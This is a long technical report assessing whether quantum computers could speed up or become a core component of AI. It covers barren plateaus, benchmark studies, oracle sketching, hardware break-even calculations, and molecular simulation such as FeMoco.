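A quantum circuit with adjustable settings can replace a neural network rather than speed it up. *Quantum Artificial Intelligence* (Klusch, Lässig and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way to train such a circuit. The quantum computer encodes an input, applies operations with adjustable angles and measures the result. A classical computer then changes the angles to improve the result, and the process repeats. These circuits are popular largely because they can be small enough to run on today's hardware.

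Trainable quantum circuits are slow to train even when training succeeds. In a classical network, the backward pass calculates how the error changes with every weight, using about twice as much computation as making the prediction, because the computer stores and reuses intermediate results. A quantum computer can't store and reuse its intermediate states this way. The standard method is to run the circuit at two settings of each angle, so one training step for a circuit with 100 billion angles would need 200 billion different experiments, each repeated many times.

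In many circuits the slopes are also too small to measure. McClean, Boixo and colleagues proved in *Barren plateaus in quantum neural network training landscapes* (2018) that for a wide class of circuits with random starting angles, the slopes average zero and their typical size shrinks exponentially as the number of qubits grows. They confirmed the effect in simulations of up to 24 qubits. In a standard case, a typical slope in a circuit with n qubits is about 2^(−n/2), or around 3 × 10⁻⁸ at 50 qubits. Because each measurement is random, telling a slope that small apart from zero takes about 2⁵⁰ runs. At a million runs a second, measuring a single slope would take more than 30 years.

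Early classical networks also had vanishing slopes, but those shrank with the number of layers, and a classical computer can calculate a tiny number precisely with little extra computing time. On a quantum computer, every extra digit of precision multiplies the number of runs needed.

Researchers have since found many circuits that provably avoid barren plateaus. Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues (2023) argue in *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?* that the structure that makes these circuits trainable usually also lets a classical computer simulate them. The mathematical objects describing an n-qubit circuit belong to a space with 4ⁿ dimensions. Two typical objects in such a large space barely overlap, and the quantity being optimized in training is an overlap of this kind, so changing the circuit's angles hardly changes it. The known remedies confine the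 relevant part of the calculation to a much smaller space. Once researchers identify that space, a classical computer can do the calculation there.

A shallow circuit is the easiest example. Suppose that 1,000 qubits stand in a line, ten layers of operations connect neighbours, and the experimenter measures one qubit. Only about 20 qubits are close enough to influence the result, so a simulation can ignore the other 980. Describing 20 qubits takes about a million amplitudes, a space small enough for a laptop to handle easily. Cerezo and colleagues found a small space of this kind in each of the 11 standard families they examined. Some of the classical simulations first need measurements from a quantum computer, for example of a complicated starting state, but the training can then run entirely on classical hardware.

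This pattern is strong but has known exceptions, including an artificial one that Cerezo and colleagues constructed themselves. A circuit might also have a barren plateau overall but train well from a carefully chosen starting point. *Taming Barren Plateaus in Arbitrary Parameterized Quantum Circuits without Sacrificing Expressibility* (2025) describes how to modify any circuit so that it has no plateau. If classical computers could simulate all the modified circuits on average, they could also simulate arbitrary circuits on average, and it is not known whether they can.

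According to *Research progress on quantum neural networks and quantum machine learning* (2026), the known exceptions mimic algorithms such as Shor's and have no practical value for machine learning. *Structure makes quantum circuits trainable* (2026) argues that a circuit without a plateau need not be easy to simulate, but classical methods can simulate all the paper's examples. *Barren Plateaus Beyond Observable Concentration* (March 2026) still treated it as an open question whether one circuit can both avoid plateaus and have a quantum advantage.

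### What the benchmarks found

Proofs about worst cases and averages can miss methods that work in practice, as classical deep learning did long before anyone could explain it, so the best check is a fair experiment. Bowles and colleagues, who found that removing entanglement from the best quantum neural network did not worsen its performance, designed their study to avoid favouring quantum or classical models. They chose influential quantum models through a partly random procedure, followed the original designs closely and tuned the settings of both kinds of model. They compared the quantum models with ordinary classical ones, such as a simple neural network and a support vector machine, which separates two classes with a boundary.

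The tasks were all two-way classifications, including telling apart shrunken images of handwritten digits and separating points on either side of a flat boundary. Ordinary classical models did best in all three groups of models tested. The quantum models did particularly badly on the flat boundary, which should have been the easiest task. They did not catch up when the problems were made harder, and models that stored inputs as amplitudes, the method HHL uses, were among the worst. Hybrid models performed much like the classical networks around them, which suggests that an ordinary layer could replace the quantum one.

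These results contrast sharply with the published literature. Bowles and colleagues reviewed 55 papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned quantum machine learning and outperforming. About 40% claimed that a quantum model had beaten a classical one, and only three reported that it had not. The search term favours positive claims, although other terms gave similar results. Some popular tests also become nearly meaningless when simplified. When researchers shrink the digit images to 4 × 4 pixels to fit them on a small quantum computer, 70% of the test images also appear in the training set.

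Such small tests can't rule out an advantage that appears at 100 qubits, but they weaken the many claims that small experiments already show one.

### Proved advantages in learning

Under standard assumptions, quantum computers provably outperform classical ones on some learning tasks. The usual examples build a code-breaking problem into the data. For instance, dividing successive powers of 3 by 7 leaves the remainders 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Suppose the first three are labeled "yes" and the last three "no". If a very large prime replaces 7, the labels look random to any known efficient classical learner. A quantum computer can use a relative of Shor's algorithm to find each number's place in the sequence, which makes the rule obvious.

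This proves that quantum learning can be exponentially faster on ordinary classical data. The result is little help with photographs or text, because there is no evidence that their patterns depend on discrete logarithms. Huang, Broughton and colleagues (2025), in *Generative quantum advantage for classical and quantum problems*, note that such proofs often depend on artificial problems or on QRAM, and that the same theory tends to find no advantage for general data. Quantum learning looks much more promising when the data itself consists of quantum states from an experiment.

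Huang and colleagues, mostly at Google, tried to get closer to modern generative AI by designing quantum circuits that a classical computer can train efficiently but, under standard assumptions, can't efficiently sample from. The classical computer avoids barren plateaus by training small pieces of the circuit separately. Only generating new outputs requires a quantum computer. This design fits the definition of a core component better than most proposals do, because the trained model would be useless without quantum hardware.

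The method ran on 68 physical qubits, which represented a wider, shallower circuit of 816 qubits through a mathematical mapping. The training data came from a circuit of the same family with known settings, and the task was to recover those settings and produce similar strings of bits. The quantum models did better than transformers and decision trees as the problem grew. However, 816 qubits of this shallow kind are not expected to be beyond classical simulation. The claim to have gone beyond it rests on an earlier 67-qubit random-circuit experiment, which corresponds to 34,304 shallow qubits when mapped onto the new design. About a million samples would be enough to learn that circuit.

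The quantum model had a large advantage because it had the same structure as the process that made the data, while a transformer had to learn that structure from scratch. The experiment would matter much more for AI if someone found valuable real-world data that such quantum circuits fit well. Huang and colleagues list this as a remaining problem.

### Quantum oracle sketching

The most direct challenge to the data-loading objection is quantum oracle sketching, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in April 2026. It needs no QRAM. The quantum computer reads one random piece of data at a time, makes a small change to its own state and discards the data.

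Suppose the data is a list of N positions, each holding 0 or 1, and a quantum algorithm needs to look up all of them in superposition. The lookup should flip the sign of the amplitude at each position that holds a 1. Each time a sample with a 1 arrives, the computer rotates the phase at that position slightly. After enough samples, the phase at every position with a 1 has turned through about half a circle, which flips the amplitude's sign. Random sampling makes some rotations a little too large or small, but the errors at different positions don't build on one another. To make Q lookups with total error ε, the method needs about NQ²/ε samples. With a million positions, 100 lookups and an error of 0.1, that is about 100 billion samples, ignoring constants.

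Zhao and colleagues extended the method to linear equations, classification and finding the main pattern in a data set. For suitable data, they proved that a quantum computer whose size grows only with a power of log N can do these tasks, while a classical computer with much less than N memory can't do them with the same number of samples. The proof uses the fact that a classical computer with S bits of memory can carry at most S bits from one block of data to the next. If the information it needs is spread across many blocks, it needs either more memory or far more data. The result doesn't depend on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard. They also give a method for reading out a small classical model that can label new examples, so their analysis accounts for both loading and readout.

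They then estimated the memory saving on real data sets, including film reviews and measurements of gene activity in single cells. In these estimates, the quantum method used fewer than 60 logical qubits and matched the accuracy of classical methods that held 10,000 to a million times as many numbers in memory. They did the calculations on classical computers, and predicted the quantum method's accuracy from its mathematical guarantees instead of simulating the full quantum circuits. The classical methods were general-purpose, and specialised ones might need less memory.

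The quantum advantage is in memory, and AI developers are seldom short of memory for their data. Ten trillion tokens take up some 20 to 40 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. As N grows, a classical computer that can store the whole data set takes about as long as the quantum computer, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the classical computer may be faster in practice. The quantum method looks more promising when data arrives too fast to store, as it does from particle colliders, or when the data keeps changing. For changing data, Zhao and colleagues proved that a classical computer with too little memory also needs far more samples.

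Each small rotation can also take many operations. In *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching*, Markidis (2026) tested a version of the method that prepares the whole circuit in advance, using it to match related DNA sequences. In a simulation with 32 artificial sequences, 8,192 samples were enough to find a relative 99% of the time. But even with only eight sequences and 1,024 samples, a nine-qubit circuit needed about 398,000 two-qubit operations after a compiler had merged repeated rotations. The best machine in Proctor and colleagues' benchmark handled programs of about 1,500 operations. Preparing the circuit in advance also gives up the method's memory advantage, which requires a computer that holds its quantum state intact while new data streams in.

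### Could someone still find the right algorithm?

No leading AI company has reported using a quantum computer to train or run its main models. On its own, this is weak evidence against a quantum speedup, because the hardware is still too small. Sevilla points out that parallel computing made deep learning practical long after people had invented neural networks, and quantum computers could do the same for some neglected method. One candidate is a class of models that learn by drawing samples from complicated probability distributions. These models need more computing power than anyone has been willing to give them, and quantum computers might draw the samples faster.

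The theoretical record is more informative. In the 18 years since HHL, many able people with strong incentives have looked for a large end-to-end speedup on the dense, data-heavy work that dominates AI, and they haven't found one. Intelligence doesn't seem to require quantum speedups either, since the brain apparently works without them. Sevilla takes this as a sign that they are either hard to exploit or of limited use for general-purpose AI.

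AI systems now help with the search, so the next 18 years could look very different. An AI model proved that the quartic advantage for dense matrices is real, and another found the lattice algorithm that surprised cryptographers in November 2026. But AI can find classical algorithms just as well. Tang found a classical algorithm that matched a quantum one while trying to confirm the quantum advantage, and AI might find several more such matches. Faster discovery makes the outcome less certain without clearly favouring quantum computers.

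It also can't get around proven limits. Reading 10 trillion tokens one at a time takes any computer at least 10 trillion steps, and a blind search through N possibilities takes at least about √N steps. A breakthrough is therefore more likely to come from changing what AI systems do than from doing today's matrix multiplications faster. The most promising change would be towards problems with a short description, a long calculation and a short answer that is easy to check, such as searching for proofs or designing molecules.

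An exponential end-to-end speedup for training or running networks like today's therefore looks very unlikely, perhaps 1–2%. The chance of such a speedup for some future kind of AI is higher, though much harder to estimate, and the later transformative AI arrives, the higher that chance is.

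## Calculating whether a speedup survives the cost of quantum hardware

A quantum algorithm can take fewer steps than a classical one and still finish later, because each step is much slower. On plausible hardware, these slower steps cancel out quadratic speedups for nearly everything AI systems do. Fourth-power and exponential speedups can survive, but mostly for calculations far smaller than running a large neural network.

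### Why quantum operations are slow

A quantum computer must repeatedly check its qubits for errors while it calculates. *The Pinnacle Architecture* gives typical estimates of a microsecond to a millisecond for one round of checking, depending on the hardware. The checks can also be wrong, so most designs repeat them about d times for each logical operation, where d is the code distance. *Benchmarking fault-tolerant quantum computing hardware via QLOPS* (2025) includes this repetition in its measure of speed. At a code distance of 30 and a microsecond per round, even an easy operation takes about 30 microseconds.

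Hard operations take longer because the machine must first prepare magic states for them. One such operation is the Toffoli gate, which flips one bit if two others are both 1. Babbush, McClean and colleagues estimated in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (2020) that it takes about 170 microseconds. A few transistors do an equivalent job in well under a nanosecond.

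A larger machine can prepare many magic states at once, but many operations still have to wait for the decoded result of an earlier measurement. Engineers call this delay the reaction time, and according to *The Fast for the Curious* (2025), it limits how far extra qubits can speed up a calculation. If the reaction time is ten microseconds, the conventional minimum, a chain of operations that each depend on the one before can't run faster than 100,000 a second. Delays from slow decoding also compound, as *On Reaction Depth and Fast Fault-Tolerant Boolean Logic* (2026) explains, because a waiting machine keeps producing error data that the decoder has to process.

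Quantum computers also move data slowly. *Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (Hoefler, Häner and Troyer, 2023) considers an optimistic future machine with 10,000 logical qubits and ten-microsecond operations. It could input or output at most one gigabit a second, compared with 10,000 for an Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip. At those rates, reading a neural network's 100 billion 16-bit weights once would take the quantum computer 27 minutes and the A100 a sixth of a second.

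### The break-even point

Suppose a problem has N candidate answers and a classical computer evaluates C of them a second, so checking them all takes N/C seconds. A quantum computer with a quadratic speedup needs about √N evaluations. At Q evaluations a second, that takes √N/Q seconds. The two tie when

N/C = √N/Q, which gives N = (C/Q)²

and the time at which they tie is √N/Q = C/Q².

Suppose C = 10¹⁵, roughly what one AI chip can manage for very simple operations, and Q = 10⁴, close to the speed of the factoring design that Proctor and colleagues used as a target. That design would take about 12 hours to perform 700 million hard operations, or 16,000 a second. The chip and the quantum computer then tie at N = 10²², after 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, and the chip finishes first on any smaller problem. Against 100,000 such chips, the quantum computer ties at N = 10³², after roughly 32,000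 years.

With a fourth-power speedup, the quantum computer needs only N^(1/4) evaluations. It ties with the classical hardware when N = (C/Q)^(4/3), and both then take (C/Q)^(1/3)/Q seconds. This break-even time is about half a second against one chip and about 20 seconds against 100,000 chips.

These rates are only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on Q. If Q rises tenfold, a quadratic speedup breaks even a hundred times sooner.

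| Quantum evaluations per second | Quadratic, one chip | Quadratic, 100,000 chips | Fourth-power, one chip | Fourth-power, 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,200 years | 320 million years | 4 minutes | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 116 days | 32,000 years | 0.5 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 100,000 | 28 hours | 320 years | 0.02 seconds | 1 second |
| 10 million | 10 seconds | 12 days | under 0.1 milliseconds | 2 milliseconds |

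The slowest and fastest rows come from company plans. *Quantum Computing Technology Roadmaps and Capability Assessment for Scientific Computing* (2025) found only two companies whose roadmaps give logical clock speeds. Pasqal, which uses neutral atoms, plans for 10 to 100 or more operations a second, and OQC, a British company, plans for 1 million to 10 million.

Quadratic speedups seem practical at OQC's top speed if each evaluation takes a single operation, as the table assumes. If each evaluation took 1,000 operations on both machines, all the times in the table would be 1,000 times longer, and the 12 days in the last row would become 32 years. Running dependent operations one after another at OQC's top speed would also require a reaction time of 0.1 microseconds, a hundredth of the usual assumption.

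### Sharing a search among many quantum computers

Splitting the N candidates equally among m quantum computers makes the search only √m times faster, because each computer takes about √(N/m) steps to search its share of N/m. A hundred quantum computers finish ten times sooner than one but do ten times as much work in total, while a hundred classical chips finish a hundred times sooner than one and do no extra work.

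Zalka, in *Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal*, proved that no other way of running the search in parallel does better than splitting it among separate machines, even if the queries are entangled. In reply to a comment on the 2019 paper, Sevilla likewise expected real speedups to be less than quadratic because running in parallel loses part of the gain. Zalka's proof covers only unstructured search, though, and *How significant are the known collision and element distinctness quantum algorithms?* notes that problems with more structure might parallelize better.

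Under the square-root rule, meeting a deadline can take a huge number of quantum computers. Karagiannis (2026), in *Machine-Checked Depth-Constrained Costs for Grover Attacks on AES and SHA-2*, calculated that it would take about 140 million of them to find a 128-bit encryption key about 12,000 times faster than one could. Better algorithms can change only the constant factor. Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, used teams of AI agents to design circuits for parallel search. The circuits were up to 1.22 times faster than existing methods at finding any one of several right answers and up to 2.57 times faster at finding them all, but they were no faster when there was only one right answer.

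The rule is less damaging when both sides add machines. If m quantum computers compete with p chips, the break-even time for a quadratic speedup is (p/m) × C/Q². With equal numbers, it is again 116 days, although for a larger problem. The relevant ratio p/m is the number of chips one could buy for the price of a quantum computer. If that were 1,000, which is only a guess, the break-even time would be about 320 years.

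By the same formula, speed matters more than qubit count. A code that needs a tenth of the qubits lets engineers build ten machines instead of one, which cuts the break-even time tenfold, while making each operation ten times faster cuts it a hundredfold. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) gives designs for breaking elliptic-curve encryption with 10,000 to 26,000 atoms, a large saving, but mainly in qubit count. Atoms are also slow. One experiment in *Architectural mechanisms of a universal fault-tolerant quantum computer* (2025) took 42 milliseconds for each layer of logical operations, although a faster version should take about 4.

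### The case against quadratic speedups

Babbush and colleagues, at Google, used a more general version of the break-even formula:

T* = t_Q × (t_Q × S / t_C)^(1/(k−1))

Here t_Q and t_C are the times for one quantum and one classical evaluation, S is how much faster the classical side gets by running in parallel, and k is the power of the quantum speedup (2 for quadratic). They applied it to a deliberately easy function and to simulated annealing, an optimisation method that makes random changes and gradually stops accepting bad ones. The easy function needs only 100 Toffoli gates, so t_Q is 17 milliseconds and t_C is 33 nanoseconds. For simulated annealing on a 512-variable problem, t_Q is 440 milliseconds and t_C is 7 nanoseconds.

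| Speedup | Easy function, one processor core | Easy function, million-fold parallelism | Annealing, one core | Annealing, million-fold parallelism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 2.4 hours | 280 years | 320 days | 880,000 years |
| Cubic | 12 seconds | 3.4 hours | 58 minutes | 40 days |
| Fourth-power | 1.4 seconds | 2.3 minutes | 2.9 minutes | 4.9 hours |

Nobody expects a fourth-power speedup for annealing, so the bottom row is only hypothetical. With a quadratic speedup, annealing would still take 32 days to break even against thousandfold classical parallelism, even if Toffoli gates were 100 times faster. Gates 1,000 times faster would cut that to under eight hours, but Babbush and colleagues think they would probably require a significant breakthrough.

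Hoefler and colleagues asked how complicated the evaluated function could be if their optimistic quantum computer had to outperform a single custom-built classical chip within a million seconds, or about 12 days. A quadratic speedup leaves time for only a fifth of one 16-bit multiplication per evaluation. A cubic speedup allows about 46,000 multiplications, and a fourth-power speedup allows 2.8 million. They concluded that quadratic speedups, including those proposed for many machine learning methods, won't be practical.

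Their calculation assumes that the classical chip can do most of each evaluation in parallel. If every operation had to wait for the previous one, a quadratic speedup would allow several thousand multiplications, but they consider that case extremely unrealistic. Neural networks don't work that way, since matrix multiplication suits parallel chips almost perfectly.

A large neural network far exceeds even the limit for a fourth-power speedup. A model with 100 billion weights does about 100 billion multiplications per token, some 36,000 times that limit. Hoefler and colleagues' quantum computer would do about 10,500 multiplications a second, so it would take 110 days to produce one token and 300 years to produce a 1,000-token answer. Finding one right answer in 10,000 would take 80 rounds of amplitude amplification, or 24,000 years. A single A100 at peak speed could generate all 10,000 answers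 in about an hour and a half. Quantum search over a language model's outputs is therefore hopeless on any such machine, and a useful quantum component would have to search over something much simpler.

### Newer estimates for larger speedups

Later work has mostly confirmed the finding about quadratic speedups. *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (2026) reviews studies of search and lattice problems that reached similar conclusions. But researchers have also found larger speedups for some optimisation and sampling problems, and have fully estimated the hardware needed to achieve them.

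The most detailed of these is for 8-SAT, the puzzle of setting each variable to true or false so that a long list of conditions, each involving eight variables, all hold. *Threshold for Fault-tolerant Quantum Advantage with the Quantum Approximate Optimization Algorithm* (Omanakuttan, He and colleagues, 2025) combines amplitude amplification with a quantum method that makes good answers more likely before the search begins. By the paper's formulas, the classical solver's time grows as about 2^(0.176n) for n variables and the quantum time as about 2^(0.044n), a fourth-power speedup. The quantum computer breaks even at 179 variables, with a 15-hour run, and is 100 times faster at 233 variables, with an 82-hour run.

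The quantum computer would need 73.9 million physical qubits, nearly 200 times as many as the *Pinnacle* design needs to break RSA in a day. The classical computer also has only 46 processor cores, because Omanakuttan and colleagues gave it the same energy as the quantum computer's error decoding. With plausible improvements in error correction, they estimate that 8.9 million qubits could match a supercomputer's 725,760 cores after 2.9 hours. That is much stronger evidence that a fourth-power speedup can make a quantum computer competitive with a large classical machine. However, the puzzles are random, and real ones often have patterns that classical solvers exploit.

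The apparent speedup also depends heavily on which classical solver is used for comparison. Earlier studies used solvers whose running time grew at least as fast as 2^(0.345n). The same quantum method would have appeared to have nearly an eighth-power speedup over those solvers.

Incudini and Mazzola (2026), in *Practical advantage beyond the quadratic speedup limit with fully-quantum walks*, studied a task closer to machine learning, the random sampling that some neglected models rely on. The ordinary quantum method has a quadratic speedup and breaks even after about 1,000 years. Their method also uses quantum physics to propose each new sample. This gives it roughly a sixth-power speedup, and it breaks even in under a day under the same optimistic assumptions about hardware.

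With a sixth-power speedup, 100,000 times more classical computing would lengthen the break-even time only tenfold, so the quantum advantage could hold even against an AI cluster. But the speedup is extrapolated from systems small enough to simulate exactly. Nobody has proved that it continues in larger systems, or shown that models trained on such samples would rival today's networks.

Exponential speedups offset the overhead of quantum hardware even better. *Quantum-classical crossover in fault-tolerant quantum dynamics simulation* (2026) estimates that 370,000 physical qubits could simulate a chain of 100 interacting quantum particles in about two hours, while the classical method it considers would take about 100 years. Moving data takes almost no time because the input is a short description of the physics and the output is a few measured quantities.

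AI is also reducing the resources that quantum programs need. Shirobokov and colleagues' agents cut the product of qubit count and hard-operation count by a factor of 2.5 to 12 in three scientific simulations. If a twelvefold saving applied entirely to the time per evaluation, a quadratic speedup would break even 144 times sooner. The break-even time against 100,000 chips would fall from 32,000 years to about 220, which is still too long to be useful.

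### Estimates for training neural networks

Junyu Liu and colleagues' training algorithm could give an exponential speedup for sparse networks under certain conditions. It turns a stretch of training into one large system of linear equations, which a quantum computer solves. In *A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training*, Wolf, Sakhnenko and colleagues (2026) estimated what this would take in practice for 100 training steps, assuming that only 100 weights in the solution are nonzero.

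If we count only the time to solve the equations, the quantum computer becomes faster than a classical solver at about 1,000 weights. But the answer must also be read out, and recovering 100 weights to within 1% takes about 10 billion runs of the whole calculation. Including readout moves the break-even point to about a million weights, where the calculation would take about 10¹⁹ seconds, more than 20 times the age of the universe.

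The last stage of the analysis compares the whole method with ordinary training. To set up the equations, a classical computer must first calculate one gradient, which takes time proportional to the number of weights. Ordinary training calculates 100 gradients over the same 100 steps, so the quantum method can be at most about 100 times faster, however large the network. It breaks even only above 10²⁰ weights, a billion times the size of a 100-billion-weight model.

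Several assumptions favor the quantum computer. Wolf and colleagues compared it with a single processor doing a billion operations a second, about 200,000 times slower than an A100, and assumed the quantum computer's hard operations take 10 nanoseconds instead of Babbush and colleagues' 170 microseconds. They also made an assumption that hurts the quantum computer, using an inefficient quantum solver because it was the only kind with a published hardware estimate. Newer solvers need far fewer steps, but even a millionfold improvement would only cut 10¹⁹ seconds to 10¹³ seconds, or about 300,000 years.

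Trainable quantum circuits avoid this readout problem but have others. An error-corrected machine can't rotate a qubit by an arbitrary angle directly, so it approximates each rotation with a sequence of hard operations. A compiler must find a new sequence whenever training changes the angle, as *Hybrid Quantum Neural Networks* (2026) explains. In Omanakuttan and colleagues' design, a rotation takes 25 to 29 hard operations. At 27 operations per rotation and 10,000 operations a second, a circuit with a million angles takes 45 minutes to run once. With two runs for every angle, one training step would take about 170 years on one machine, even without repeating any measurement. A machine that performed many rotations at once would be faster, but a million angles is tiny by the standards of modern AI.

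### AI clusters and planned quantum computers

Planned quantum computers are tiny compared with the classical computing already in use. Meta trained its 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, released in 2023, on 2,048 A100 chips for 21 days, and today's largest clusters have hundreds of thousands of newer chips. IBM's planned Starling quantum computer could perform 100 million operations in one program, while a single A100 does that many 16-bit multiplications in half a microsecond. The US Department of Energy wants later machines that can perform up to 10 billion hard operations, which an A100 would match in about 50 microseconds.

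The comparison shows how many fewer operations a quantum algorithm must use than a classical one before it can compete, although the two kinds of operation aren't equivalent, since a quantum operation can act on a superposition of many values.

Classical computing power is also growing. If the computing power of AI clusters doubled every year, a quantum computer would have to get about 41% faster every year to keep the break-even time of a quadratic speedup from rising. For a fourth-power speedup, 19% would be enough. Quantum computing companies have set targets mainly for qubit numbers and error rates, and few have published any for speed.

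### What a core component would need

These estimates give a rough specification for a quantum computer that could be a core component of advanced AI.

| Property | Rough minimum | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup | Fourth-power, preferably exponential | Quadratic speedups take years or centuries to break even against large clusters |
| Function to evaluate | For a fourth-power speedup and an answer within an hour, about 10,000 multiplications against one chip, or 200 against 100,000 | Hoefler and colleagues' limits, scaled to one hour |
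| Data | A short input and a short answer | Input and output are about 10,000 times slower than on an AI chip |
| Speed | At least 10,000 hard operations a second | A billion operations then take 28 hours, compared with nearly four months at 100 a second |
| Size | Thousands of logical qubits and at least a billion operations | The range for most promising applications |
| Error rate | Below one in a billion operations, and below one in a trillion for the longest programs | A single uncorrected error can ruin the answer |

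The size requirement follows Shirobokov and colleagues, who put the most promising applications at 10⁹ to 10¹⁵ operations. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) similarly expects broad practical advantage at 10⁹ to 10¹² operations. At 10,000 operations a second, a program with a trillion operations would take about three years, so the upper part of either range needs much faster machines or programs that can do many operations at once. An exponential speedup would relax the limit on the function, because the classical computer's time grows so quickly that a slow quantum computer can still finish first.

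One machine that met this specification would probably not be enough. If an AI service sent a million problems a day to quantum computers and each took two hours, like the particle simulation, it would need about 83,000 machines, with 31 billion physical qubits in total. A quantum component that was essential only during training, or only for a few extremely valuable problems, could run on far fewer machines, perhaps even one.

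## Quantum computers as a tool for AI development

Quantum computers might affect AI even if they could never be a core component of it. They could produce training data for scientific models, help engineers find materials for better chips, or break the encryption that protects an AI company's secrets. These uses are much more likely than quantum computing becoming a core part of AI, so a forecaster who counts them as core will greatly overestimate that probability. If, hypothetically, there were a 50% chance that some leading AI model trains on quantum-computed data before transformative AI arrives and a 2% chance that quantum computing becomes core, using the first figure for the second would make the estimate 25 times too high.

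Announcements make this mistake easy to make. *Quantum error correction ushers quantum into the data center* (Stevens, 2026) quotes Quantinuum's chief executive, Rajeeb Hazra, predicting "AI programming quantum computers to get the data they need". The AI he describes is an ordinary program that gets data from a quantum computer. The removal test checks whether the AI needs that computer by replacing it with the best classical substitute.

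### Simulating molecules

Electrons in a molecule occupy orbitals, each of which holds up to two electrons with opposite spins. Twenty-six electrons can occupy 26 orbitals in about 100 trillion ways, and the molecule's quantum state has an amplitude for each. A classical computer must store or approximate those amplitudes, while a quantum computer can represent them with 52 qubits, one for each spin in each orbital.

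Chemists often want the ground-state energy, the lowest energy the electrons can have, because energy differences determine which reactions happen and how fast. The quantum computer starts from an approximate state supplied by a classical calculation. It then simulates the forces on the electrons and measures the energy with phase estimation, which HHL also uses. The chance of getting the ground-state energy is the squared overlap between the starting state and the true ground state, so a squared overlap of 10% means about ten runs. The input and output are short, so loading and readout are much less of a problem than in quantum machine learning.

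The standard target is FeMoco, the nitrogen-fixing cluster. *Fast quantum simulation of electronic structure by spectrum amplification* (Low, King and colleagues, 2025) lists estimates for a model with 54 orbitals. The first, from 2017, was 111 logical qubits and 50 trillion Toffoli gates. The paper's own estimate is 1,137 logical qubits and 341 million Toffoli gates, which is about 150,000 times fewer gates. A larger model with 76 orbitals takes 1,459 logical qubits and a billion gates.

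*A Denser Planar Surface Code* (Low, Huggins and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the calculation for the smaller model would take just under a month on 89,000 physical qubits, under a day on 200,000, and about 1.1 hours on 1.1 million. *Exact verification of Givens rotation circuits for efficient quantum phase estimation* (2026) reduces an estimate for the larger model from 8.7 hours to 7.8, on 4.37 million qubits. The cat-qubit design needs only 6,808 qubits, but according to *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits*, its hardware must suppress one type of error to a rate of about 10⁻¹⁶. At a rate of 10⁻¹¹, the design needs about 12,000 qubits.

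### Classical competition for the same molecules

Meanwhile, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026) solved the 76-orbital problem on classical computers in *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*. They realised that FeMoco has many competing states, most of them fairly simple. They ran hundreds of less demanding calculations to rank possible starting points and used their most accurate methods only on the best candidates. They estimate the energy to within about 1 kilocalorie per mole, the usual standard of "chemical accuracy".

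This result depends on extrapolation. The lowest energy they reached with a strict guarantee was 8.76 kilocalories per mole above their estimate, so a quantum computer could still provide a valuable check. But the cat-qubit researchers at the hardware company Alice & Bob now treat FeMoco as a benchmark rather than as proof of quantum advantage. The 76-orbital model also leaves out other orbitals, most of the surrounding protein and the motion of the atoms, so knowing its exact energy would not be enough to explain how bacteria fix nitrogen.

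Koh, Gratsea and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry*, asked how cheap a quantum computer would have to be to compete:

break-even price per quantum hour = price per core-hour × classical core-hours ÷ quantum hours

For an iron-sulphur cluster called Fe₄S₄, the quantum calculation takes about 25 hours and breaks even with the classical one at about $170 an hour, so the classical calculation costs about $4,200. At $7,000 an hour, the quantum calculation costs $175,000. That rate is optimistic, because customers pay it today to reserve a 36-qubit machine and the calculation needs millions of physical qubits. Even at that rate, classical computing was cheaper for six of the seven systems. The exception was FeMoco, whose break-even price ranged from $721 to $12,114 an hour depending on how Koh and colleagues extrapolated the classical work.

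These figures assume a slow trapped-ion machine. A machine 50 times faster at the same hourly price would break even on Fe₄S₄ at $8,500 and beat the classical method. Koh and colleagues also found that some published classical energies for the enzyme P450 were wrong by up to 20 times chemical accuracy, even though the calculations had appeared to converge. A second classical method caught these errors, though a quantum computer might also catch errors of this kind.

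### What today's machines add

Current quantum processors can't run phase estimation on molecules this large. Most demonstrations instead use the quantum processor to sample arrangements of electrons that seem important, and a classical computer then solves the problem using only those arrangements.

Merz, Shajan and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the 12,000-atom barrier with heterogeneous quantum-classical supercomputing*, simulated a protein bound to a small molecule, a system of 12,635 atoms. They split it into fragments, collected three billion samples from two IBM quantum processors over 239 hours, and used three supercomputers for the rest of the computation. The fragment energies matched the accuracy of coupled-cluster theory, a standard classical method. Highfield (2026), in *How Science Works*, describes a larger simulation of 1.17 million atoms, in which the quantum chip handled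 26 electrons and gave no obvious advantage.

Such results are hard to interpret because the classical computer does so much of the calculation. van Rossum, Cohn and Shrapnel (2026), in *Improved quantum sampling methods for molecular simulations*, showed that random guesses could reproduce benchmarks of the leading sampling method if the size of the classical calculation was unlimited. In *Observation of Improved Accuracy over Classical Sparse Ground-State Solvers* (2026), an IBM processor outperformed one important family of classical methods. This is more encouraging for quantum hardware, but still far from beating the best classical method for a molecule that somebody cares about.

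### Quantum data for scientific AI

Drug designers need energies for millions of arrangements of a molecule's atoms, so a single energy is of limited use to them. Chemists increasingly get these energies from machine-learned potentials, which are neural networks that predict energies and forces from atomic positions. *Position* (2026) therefore expects quantum computers to supply reference data for the hardest molecules and machine learning models to generalise from it. *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning* (2026) suggests that chemistry data may be quantum computing's first practical contribution to AI.

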